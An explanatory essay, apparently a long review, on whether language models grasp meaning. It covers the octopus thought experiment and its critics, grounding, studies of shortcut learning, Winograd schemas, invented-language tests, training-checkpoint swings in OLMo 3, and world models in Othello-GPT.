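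On this view, a model that has learned how "stamp", "letter", "pay" and "deliver" relate to one another has learned a good part of what they mean. Piantadosi and Hill also dispute the premise that text carries too little signal. Astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produced those movements. Similarly, a model may be able to recover the relations between human concepts from text because those concepts produced the text. Whether a given model has done so depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which nobody can tell from its training data or design. Piantadosi and Hill regard this as an empirical question, and thought the evidence in 2022 already supported the view that models had partly succeeded.

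Some of their other examples do not refute Bender and Koller's argument. "Justice" has no visible referent and an "aphid-sized accordion" does not exist, yet both expressions are meaningful. This is a problem for the view that words get their meaning by standing for objects, but Bender and Koller require only that intents be about something outside language, and they expressly allow abstract and hypothetical worlds.

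Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the case that should suit the theory best, the word "and". Logic textbooks define it by its role in inference. From A and B together one may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" one may infer either part. A model's output might always follow these rules, but the same pattern is followed by an electronic component called an AND gate, which gives a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1 and may be switching a lamp. The gate expresses the thought "A and B" only if A and B are thoughts that can be true or false. The pattern also doesn't settle which word the gate represents, because its table describes "and" if 1 stands for "true" but "or" if 1 stands for "false".

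Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reply shows that a single pattern is never enough to settle what a word means. It is less convincing against a whole network of concepts, because more relations rule out more readings. For "and" and "or", knowing that people mostly assert what they believe helps rule out the reversed reading, which would make most of their assertions false. The reply also depends on a separate argument that nothing in a language model amounts to a thought with content, which Piantadosi and Hill deny.

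The two sides are closer on the coconut example. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one aspect of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others. They agree that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut because it does not know what one looks like. They would call what it has an incomplete meaning, while Bender and Koller call it a "reflection" of meaning and allow that it can be useful. The discussion of verbal disputes covers how much of this disagreement is about the word "meaning".

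### Whether words bring their reference with them

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, object to the premise that the training data contains only expressions. They argue that these expressions have a history that connects them to the world, whether or not the learner knows about it.

They illustrate this with a student called Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a single sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and texts the news to a friend. The sentence is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke has still said something about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about him is true of somebody else. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the same sentence, they would not have said anything about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community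 of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made the case for this view of reference, called externalism, in the 1970s. Putnam argued that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still mean elms when they say "elm".

If a language model belongs to our community of speakers, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen think that chatbots look more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have proved that the models belong. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would probably accept that his words referred to things outside.

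Mandelkern and Linzen point out that their question differs slightly from Bender and Koller's, which concerns a broader notion of meaning and what a model can learn. Inherited reference may keep a model's output from being meaningless, but it does not give the model any abilities. Luke can refer to Peano without being able to answer a single question about him. By the same reasoning, the octopus could refer to coconuts and still be unable to find one on a beach or help A with the bear.

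Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that speakers inherit a word's reference only if they intend to. They quote Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be talking about the emperor. They also think that intentions are needed to settle what ambiguous words mean. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", but the object is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention fixed what "bat" meant. If a language model has no intentions, nothing fixes what "bat" means in its output, and the sentence means nothing until a reader chooses an interpretation.

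Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some intention may be necessary for reference, but only a very modest one, since small children refer to things without ever thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether language models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models lack it, and one of their reasons is that a model represents "bat" by the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. That is true only where the text enters the network. Attention then revises the vector, so later layers can distinguish the animal from the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and the behaviour it explains. Researchers can look for such connections inside a network, so they can test this part of the argument by experiment.

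By this point "grounding" has stood for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects it with other representations.
- Communicative grounding is the common ground that two speakers establish in a conversation.
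- Epistemic grounding connects it with a store of knowledge.

The octopus has plenty of relational grounding but lacks sensorimotor grounding for words such as "coconut". Coelho Mollo and Millière think referential grounding is what matters, and that a system can have it without a body or senses if it has the right causal and historical links to the world. They argue that some models trained only on text achieve it in limited domains, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback extends it because people's judgements of the answers add a standard from outside the text.

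They deliberately take no position on whether such models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what use referential grounding is if it leaves that question open. That is a fair challenge, but the distinction is useful even without an answer. Someone who says that language models "lack grounding" may mean that the models have never touched a coconut, which is true of any text-only model, or that nothing in them is about coconuts, which does not follow from the first claim.

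### How the predictions fared

Bender and Koller also tested a real model, GPT-2. They gave it the beginning of a story in which a man called Robinson cries that a bear is chasing him and he has only some sticks, and a survivalist starts to give advice. They printed the first five continuations without picking the best. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, the advice is to place the sticks over Robinson's head so that his heart will stop and he will feel no fear. Bender and Koller took this as a sign that GPT-2 had learned which words go with "bear" and "stick" but not what the words mean.

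They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation gave no number. This led them to their boldest prediction, that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

The prediction that no pure language model would manage to add three and five failed almost at once. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which had also learned only by predicting text. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right. It also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear, though only after Branwen had reworked the prompt. Neither success proves much about understanding, because GPT-3's training text must have contained "three plus five equals eight" many times, and probably plenty of official advice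 on bears.

The catapult case is less clear-cut. Bender and Koller wrote that the internal states of neural networks are insufficient to "correctly build a coconut catapult". Gyges counters with the example of an early version of GPT-4, which had reportedly learned from text alone. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, then adding the laptop, the bottle, and finally the nail on the bottle's cap. The advice was sensible, even though the system had never handled a physical object. But it does not show that the system could recognise an egg, and the octopus would need to recognise objects if somebody handed it a box of supplies.

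Bender holds that the argument never depended on the examples. In the conference chat, she wrote that the thought experiment was meant to show "what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input". Koller agreed there with a summary of the argument as the claim that some test will always expose a text-only system if the conversation is unrestricted and long enough. No list of passed tests can refute this claim, because a system could still fail a later one. But the claim is weak, and it becomes less plausible as systems pass more of the tests that people once thought decisive.

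The paper itself contains a similar way to explain away contrary evidence. Bender and Koller discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they add that accurate translation may not require understanding after all. That could be true. But if every success can be reclassified like this, the argument can no longer be used to predict what models will do, and only the claim about definitions is left.

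One of their replies is still a real prediction. They answer the suggestion that O could read more messages by pointing out that people constantly say new things, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise. Researchers have tested whether networks trained on text also learn general rules, which would let them respond to new sentences without having stored an answer to each.

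### Whether models trained on images meet the definition

Bender and Koller allowed that a system could conceivably learn meaning if it receives "grounding data of some kind" in addition to form, to the extent that the data represents the communicative intent.

Photographs with captions are such data. Bender and Koller define form as a realisation of language, so pixels count as form only when they show writing, and a picture of a dog is not form. A model trained on captioned photographs therefore gets expressions paired with the appearances of the things they are about, which the octopus never had. It can learn to count the jumping dogs, as the photograph test required. This is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument, because their imaginary model failed for lack of any link between its photographs and its text.

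Captioned photographs provide a good part of the conventional meaning of words for visible things, but much less of what people are trying to achieve with those words. If the caption is "What a cute dog!", a learner can connect "dog" with one region of the picture, but cannot tell from the picture whether the writer wanted to share a pleasant moment or sell a puppy. Photographs also help little with words such as "mortgage".

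Later stages of training fill some of the gap. People's ratings of a model's answers carry information about what the person asking wanted, and Bender and Koller mention dialogues marked for success as a possible source of grounding. When a program runs the model's code and training rewards code that works, the model gets the information that was missing from the Java example. Gyges concludes that every model trained in this way has access to meaning by Bender and Koller's criterion. That is right about access, but Bender and Koller say only that such a system can "conceivably" learn meaning, and a model might still use the extra data badly.

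Gyges is less fair in accusing the paper of ignoring systems that combined text with images, which had existed since at least 2015. Bender and Koller cite work on image captions and call the approach "an exciting avenue of research".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that images help. They argue that a transformer only handles vectors and cannot know whether these stand for words, proteins or "the brain activity of a fish". But the signals that reach a human brain are unlabelled too, so if unlabelled input ruled out meaning, it would rule it out for people as well. The optic and auditory nerves both deliver electrical impulses, and a child's brain has to learn how these relate to the world from their patterns and from what happens when the child acts.

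Bender and Koller's argument therefore does not cover a chatbot that has learned from pictures, ratings and the results of running code. A sceptic about such a system needs evidence that it has failed to learn the connections available in its data, for example because it relies on shortcuts that happen to give the right answers.

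## Memorised patterns or general rules

Bender and Koller assumed that a learner without access to meaning would have to memorise a reply to every possible message. Similarly, if the surface claim is right and a model's output can be explained by which word forms tend to occur together, models should do well where familiar word patterns point to the right answer and badly where they point to a wrong one. In two 2019 studies that tested this, the models failed badly. Later results were mixed, and in 2026 a single network passed, then failed, then again passed the same test during its training.

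### How to tell a shortcut from a rule

If a superficial cue, or shortcut, gives the same answers as the rule, an ordinary test cannot show which one a model is using. The tester has to build cases where the two give different answers.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models use shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence implies a second. One possible shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first.

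| First sentence | Second sentence | Shortcut | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes | No |

Only the second pair can show whether a model uses the rules of English or the shortcut. Suppose a model uses the rules on a share *r* of the questions and the shortcut on the rest, and applies both without error. It scores 100% on pairs like the first, whatever *r* is, and *r* on pairs like the second. If 95% of a test consists of pairs like the first, the total score is 0.95 + 0.05*r*, so a model that never uses the rules still gets 95%.

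The standard training set for this task was lopsided in this way. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in it where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. Of those 261, 133 had a negation only in the first sentence, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut, answering "no" whenever such a negation appears, without learning why the first shortcut fails.

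### The findings that made the surface claim credible

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates to test word overlap and two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken string of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly imply "The actor danced". The other is to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause within it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly imply "The artist slept". The shortcut being tested gave the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

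All four models in the study, including BERT, scored high on the ordinary test. On the new pairs, they were nearly always right where the shortcut gave the right answer. Where it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so scores this low are good evidence that the models were applying something like the shortcut. BERT got 0% on pairs that only swapped the two people, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

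The errors probably came more from the training examples than from the network. Other research had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. The network therefore had the information, but training on this task had rarely required using it. When McCoy and colleagues added examples of the difficult kind to the training data, the errors became less severe.

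A second study from 2019, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), tested BERT on arguments. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible background assumptions, called warrants, and the model has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run got 77% right, against about 80% for people without training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao because nobody had given BERT the necessary knowledge about search engines and monopolies.

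With the claim and the reason removed, BERT was given only the two warrants, so there was no argument to understand. Its best run still got 71%, because the wording of the warrants contained cues to the correct answer. The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64% of the questions it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and picking that warrant was right 61% of the time. BERT was also combining this cue with subtler ones, since "not" alone was almost useless on the questions held back for the final test.

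To remove such cues, Niven and Kao added a mirror image of every question, with the claim negated and the other warrant now correct. A rule that looks only at the warrants and gets 71% of the original questions right would get 29% of the mirrored ones right, for an average of exactly 50%. BERT's best run on the expanded test got 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That conclusion is fair for this version of BERT, which had learned the task from only 1,210 examples.

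*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), the paper that introduced the test, nearly identified the problem. It reports that models did no better than guessing after mirrored questions were added to their training data, and concludes that the task can't be solved just by looking at the words that occur in it. A better explanation is that the mirrored questions removed the cue the models depended on.

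### The defeat of the Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to rule out shortcuts by proposing a test that uses pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, quotes a popular example: "The trophy did not fit into the suitcase because it was too small." "It" refers to the suitcase, but if "small" becomes "large", "it" refers to the trophy. A program that ignores the last word gives the same answer for both sentences and scores 50%. To do better, it seemed, a program would need to know something about trophies and suitcases. The original collection had 273 such problems and was named after Terry Winograd, a pioneer of language-processing programs.

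In 2018 a system scored 57.1% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, becoming the first to beat chance, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached 90.1%, about as good as a person. Kocijan, Davis, the sceptic Gary Marcus and colleagues reviewed these results in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) and noted that the successful systems had received further training on problems of the same kind.

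The twin sentences block shortcuts that ignore the changed word, but a model can still use a shortcut based on that word. In "The nurse visited the patient because he was ill," for example, a model can link "he" to the patient without considering who visited whom, because "ill" appears near "patient" far more often than near "nurse". A good schema has to avoid such associations in both versions of the sentence, which is hard to do by hand and harder still for the thousands of examples needed for training.

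Porada found that success on this kind of problem does not necessarily carry over to pronouns in ordinary text. Language models that beat earlier systems on the special problems could lose to them on pronouns from newspapers and other documents. In an experiment that Porada first published in 2021, models of RoBERTa's generation could rate "a person breathing" as highly plausible and "a dentist breathing" as implausible. A system that applied the fact that dentists are people would not do this. The surface claim predicts this result, because people write about dentists drilling more often than about dentists breathing.

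Forecasts based on the failures also proved too pessimistic. In 2022 researchers extrapolated from the scores of Gopher, a DeepMind model, on Winogrande, a much larger collection of Winograd-style problems. They estimated that such a model would need at least 2 quadrillion parameters (weights) to match people, about 5,000 times as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model has. A year later GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande, against roughly 94% for people.

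### Familiar tasks with altered rules

By 2023, language models could do so much that a new explanation became popular. The models might have learned real procedures, but only for the versions of a task common in the training text. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eleven tasks, each in a standard version and a version with an altered rule.

Addition is the simplest case. In base ten, 46 + 37 is 83, but in base nine, which has no digit 9, it is 84. The units add up to thirteen, which is one nine plus four, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8. Only the point at which to carry has changed. Someone who has learned how addition works can adapt, but someone who has learned typical sums will tend to answer 83. Other tasks involved a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops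 in each other's starting squares.

GPT-4 and the other models did clearly worse on the altered versions across the tasks, but often better than chance. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the altered rule, for example by asking for the next number after a given one in the new base. Models could pass this check and still get the sums wrong. These results don't fit a model that only recited, which would have failed the altered versions completely, or one with a fully general procedure, which would have done almost as well as on the originals.

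People also slow down and make mistakes in base nine. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect that a person who understands the task would get it right with enough time. This makes the comparison with GPT-4 a little unfair, because a model that answers immediately has no time to use. Reasoning models can work through the carrying step by step, so results from 2023 are a poor guide to what they can do. (Altered school arithmetic problems, such as those in GSM-Symbolic, belong with the tests of reasoning.)

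### Facts that work in one direction only

Somebody who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can usually also name her son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often cannot, and named both this failure and their paper "the reversal curse". GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it correctly named the child in only 33%.

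That comparison has a weakness, since far more text on the web starts from Tom Cruise than from his mother. Berglund and colleagues therefore also invented people, such as a composer called Uriah Hawthorne, and trained models on sentences about them. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, GPT-3 supplied the name from the description about 97% of the time. Given the name, it produced the description about 0.1% of the time, and the right answer was no more probable than a random one.

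The training procedure is a plausible explanation. Training on a sentence that begins with "Uriah Hawthorne" and then describes him makes the description more probable after his name, but it does not make his name more probable after the description. To learn the reverse, the model would have to apply a general rule during training, that if A is B then B is A, and next-token prediction does not require this.

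The same models had no trouble reversing a fact when it was in the prompt. If a prompt states that Uriah Hawthorne composed a certain piece, a model can say who composed it. So the failure concerns how networks store facts. Newer models still learn most of their facts by predicting the next token, so the asymmetry probably persists for facts that their training text gives in only one order. It matters less when a chatbot can look the fact up, because the fact is then in the prompt.

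### Correct definitions and wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) studied a different gap, between explaining a concept and using it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then supplied a missing word in an ABAB poem, but the word did not rhyme. When they asked GPT-4o whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

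The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly. They report errors on a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than chance. The average was 0.55 for recognising examples of a concept, and 0.40 each for producing and editing them.

Mancoridis and colleagues base their main argument on how exams work. A few questions can test whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and teachers choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a model can pass the same exam without the understanding that a pass would show in a student. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the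 Great.

The argument about exams is sound, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. Many people can define a sonnet but not write one, so some gap between defining and applying a concept is normal. The contradiction in the rhyme example, where a model rejects a word it has just supplied, is better evidence that models differ from people. In a separate test, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples of a concept and then judge them. All seven models contradicted themselves, some much more often than others. They included one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, so writing out intermediate steps had not removed the problem by 2025.

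### Invented languages without examples

All the altered tasks described so far resemble something in the training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead described invented languages in which correct sentences look like nothing anyone has written. They were testing what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which is close to the surface claim. According to this hypothesis, simple regularities such as which tokens occur together can explain everything a model writes.

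The results cover five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 with written-out reasoning, the same Qwen3 network without it, the openly documented OLMo 2, and a base version of Meta's Llama 3 trained only to predict text. Each model answered 50 times under each of seven sets of instructions, for 1,750 answers in total. Nearly all the instructions came in three wordings, so that a result would not depend on a single phrasing.

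Three of the seven prompts concerned rare letter pairs such as "vf", "px" and "zd". The first asked for a short story. The second listed the pairs, mentioned that one could build a language from them, and then asked for a story in English. The third listed the same pairs and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeat what they have just read, the second and third prompts should produce similar numbers of rare pairs. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all the letter pairs in an answer.

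| Model | Story, no list | List, English story | List, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 (base) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen3's low figure with reasoning is misleading because its answers include pages of reasoning in English. With those pages excluded, the figure is 62.9%. For Llama 3, the last two columns do not differ reliably.

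This experiment rules out blind repetition but little else. Any string of the listed letters counts as a success, whether or not it forms a story. Zimmerman and colleagues also point out that the prompts differ in more than the role of the list, since one contains the words "in English".

In two further sets of instructions, the models were told to write English with an extra verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw", as in "She opened danced-qw the door." One version said only that the extra verb was irrelevant, while the other stressed that it should feel random and be unrelated to the main verb. Zimmerman and colleagues compared the vectors of the two verbs to measure how similar they were in meaning. In every model, the pairs were less similar under the second version. Neighbouring verbs tend to be related in ordinary text, so the instruction had pushed the models away from a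 strong pattern in their training data. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly in this harder version.

### Two translations step by step

The last two tasks have a single expected answer, which makes them the most informative. One asks for a translation between two invented languages, A and B. The sentences mean "Mary spoke to Mary's mother. Mary's mother smiled." The first of them needs these changes:

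| Element | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary's mother" | Marypq-gvijw | pxmqiMary, from "she", "before" and "Mary" |
| Past tense | -qw | -jx |
| Order | subject, object, verb | subject, verb, object |
| Whole sentence | Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. | Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. |

The ending "-qw" exists in both languages, but in language B it marks the future, so a model that copies it changes the meaning. The prompt shows that B forms the word for John's grandfather by using "before" twice, but it contains no sample translation. The model has to work out that the word for "mother" uses "before" only once.

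In the other task, the model must answer in digits and punctuation marks, while the prompt spells out every digit as a word. The model has to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." A pronoun is 3, a 5 makes it female and a 4 makes it possessive, so "her" is 354. The space between words is 0. "Father" is 7, "mother" is 75, and a 6 makes a noun possessive, so "mother's" is 756. "Cat" is 8. "To be" is 9 and a 5 also marks the past, so "was" is 95. An exclamation mark shows positive emotion and a dash ends the sentence. The first sentence is therefore 354075608095!- and the second is 3408607095#-.

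All the models came closer to the right answer in the Mary task than random strings do, but a model could achieve this by copying the original sentence, which already shares most of its letters with the answer. Copying does not help with the digits, and the models' results there differed widely. On a scale of similarity to the right answer from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 had 0.

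Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally got an answer exactly right. The digit translation contains 22 digits, so random guessing would get them all right about once in 10²² attempts. Recall is also an unlikely explanation. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive pieces of their prompts and answers. Only one piece had any matches, all from unrelated pages about embroidery software and email links.

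They also tested a real n-gram model, which only counts strings of tokens. It can use strings of any length and drew on collections of up to 4.6 trillion tokens. They gave it twelve variants of the two translation tasks, some with part of the answer already filled in. In only one case did any collection make a piece of the correct continuation the most probable next token. This comparison is valuable because the narrowest form of the surface claim describes an n-gram model, and this one could not do the task even with the same sort of text to learn from.

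### What the invented languages do not show

Zimmerman and colleagues call the result an existence proof that at least some models can sometimes follow the content of an instruction even when it conflicts with familiar patterns. They do not claim to have found reasoning or humanlike understanding. They looked only at the output, so they cannot say what the networks did internally, or whether a model that failed had missed the rule or was merely unable to produce the answer. They also cannot inspect the commercial models' training data. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to retain fragments of one of their rules weeks later, although they think this is very unlikely to have affected the results.

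They worded their title less carefully than their text. They write that the strong parrot hypothesis fails "even for base-model LLMs", but Llama 3 was the only base model they tested. It added extra verbs and beat random strings on the Mary task, but it showed no reliable sign of following the rare-letter instructions and none with the digits. The evidence against the hypothesis is strong for models with further training but weak for base models, which Bender and colleagues had in mind in 2021.

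### A network that switches between copying and calculating

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about bare text predictors in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They studied OLMo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved throughout pretraining. Wen and colleagues gave successive checkpoints the same tests, each with a tempting pattern that leads to a wrong answer.

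In the "answer plus one" test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers happen to count upwards:

- 8 − 7 = 1
- 1 + 1 = 2
- 192 − 189 = 3
- 68 − 60 = ?

A model gives 4 if it continues the pattern of the answers and 8 if it does the subtraction. The real test put 32 solved sums before each question, so the pattern was stronger than it is here. Wen and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the two answers, so a badly formatted reply could not count as a mistake.

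| Training text read so far | Correct answers, OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion tokens | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion tokens | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion tokens | 81.7% |

The model processed 20 billion tokens between the first two checkpoints, less than 1% of what it had already processed. It went from mostly subtracting to always continuing the pattern, then back again. The change is too large for chance to explain, because a score of about 81% on 494 questions has a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19 / 494), or 1.8 percentage points.

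Similar swings occurred in the other tests. In one, the prompt labels positive film reviews as negative and vice versa, and the model has to continue with the reversed labels. Another uses the puzzle of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. In a third, the prompt lists harmless facts about an unnamed historical figure, such as the name of his dog. One large version of OLMo 3 could name the person about 90% of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onwards, but its accuracy on further questions about him, such as who his doctor was, jumped between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

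Wen and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations. Scores on ten common tests stayed steady over the same period, so the network was not getting worse in general. The swings also appeared in the underlying probabilities, so they did not come from scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. One more training step hardly changed the behaviour, even when the step was unusually large. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

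Wen and colleagues' explanation is that circuits, meaning sets of connected parts that carry out a step of computation, compete for a network's limited capacity. In their account, the latest training text determines whether the copying circuits or the more general ones win. They tested part of this by continuing to train one checkpoint on selected text. The model copied steadily when trained on text that had accompanied copying in the original run, and calculated steadily when trained on text that had accompanied calculation. This supports the role of the data, but the experiment was small and used only one test. The competition between circuits remains a hypothesis because they did not look for the circuits.

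They found no single switch for the whole network, although their name for the swings, "mode-hopping", suggests one. A checkpoint that copied in one test often followed the rule in another. Even for two collections of film reviews with reversed labels, the correlation between the scores was only 0.43. The larger model had higher correlations and followed the rule more often, while the version with 7 billion weights stayed close to 0% on some tests throughout its training.

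The "answer plus one" test is better evidence that models can switch than that they use general rules. The training text probably contained 68 − 60 = 8 many times, so a correct answer shows that the model did not simply follow the pattern in the prompt, but it may have memorised the sum. Studies of models' internals have found that models do arithmetic partly with rough heuristics. The reversed film reviews are more convincing because memorised associations lead to the wrong label. The larger models often got these right with no training except next-token prediction.

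### What survives of the surface claim

The surface claim, that statistics about word forms can explain a language model's output, is false as a general claim. Qwen3's digit translations are a clear counterexample, because those statistics cannot explain them. Bender and Koller's prediction that a system learning only from form would need to store a reply to every message also fails, at least for models like these, since nobody had stored a reply to a message about cats in a language made of digits.

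The claim that models repeat memorised patterns still explains many individual answers. A model uses a general rule on some questions but not others, and the share depends on the task, the wording and even the week in which the developers stopped training. A good exam result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will do on unusual cases than it would be for a person.

Familiar forms also still bias models towards familiar answers. In Zimmerman and colleagues' experiments, the best single predictor of difficulty was whether the answer had to avoid ordinary English. The number of rules mattered less. Most models did worse at writing in rare letter pairs, which involves one main rule, than at inserting and marking extra verbs, which involves two or three. None of the studies described here tested the strongest models of December 2026, so how strong this bias still is in them is unknown.

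A sceptic can accept all of this and keep the claim about meaning. The rules in these experiments connect forms with other forms, as when "mother's" becomes 756, and the person in Searle's Chinese room follows rules of that kind too. The digit task also requires the model to know that happiness is a positive emotion, which isn't stated in the prompt. But the model could have learned this from how people use the words "happy" and "positive", without any link to happiness itself. The sceptic can no longer say, though, that the model only strings together words that tend to occur together.

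## Whether models build an internal model of the world

According to the 2021 passage, a language model's text does not draw on any internal model of the world, such as a record of where the characters are in a story or where the pieces are in a game. Some models followed general rules in the invented languages, but a network could do that without keeping such a record, so researchers have looked for one in the activations.

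### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offered a definition because they had seen heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera:

- W is the world, in this case a real living room.
- X is the network's input, the camera picture. A function α produces it from the room.
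- Z is the set of activations at some point partway through the network. The first part of the network, f₁, computes them from the picture.
- M is the model, in this case the robot's position on a floor plan.

Two more functions lead to M. The function φ goes there directly from the world, like a person who looks at the room and marks the robot's position on the plan. The function g reads the position off the activations. The activations contain a world model if both routes give the same result, at least approximately, for every state w of the room:

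φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise almost any network would qualify, because a complicated enough g could compute the position from whatever information about the picture remained in the activations.

In practice g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact off a network's activations. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes how a probe can mislead in the extreme case. A very powerful one could extract nothing but the list of moves in a game and then compute the board by itself. An accurate probe is therefore only a start, and the definition adds three conditions:

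| Condition | What it rules out | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | The input already contains the model in an equally simple form | Train the same kind of probe on the input, or on a network with random weights |
| Emergent | The task itself asks for the state, so the output gives it away | Try to read the state off the output with an equally simple function |
| Causal | The state is present but the network makes no use of it | Change the state inside the network and see whether the output changes as predicted |

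Checking the causal condition takes an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the activations.

The definition requires only a representation of the present state, not the ability to simulate what would happen next. It also depends on how a system works internally rather than how well it performs. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by using a table of all possible move sequences, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

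### Othello-GPT

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The three researchers who wrote the later definition all worked on this experiment, so it is unsurprising that the two fit together well.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. If black opens with E3, the white disc on E4 lies between E3 and E5 and turns black. A written record of the game shows only "E3", so anyone who wants to know the colour of E4 has to work it out.

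Othello-GPT learned only from records of moves in Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which a player can move, and its task was to predict the next word. Nobody told it the rules, that there was a board, or that E3 is next to E4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

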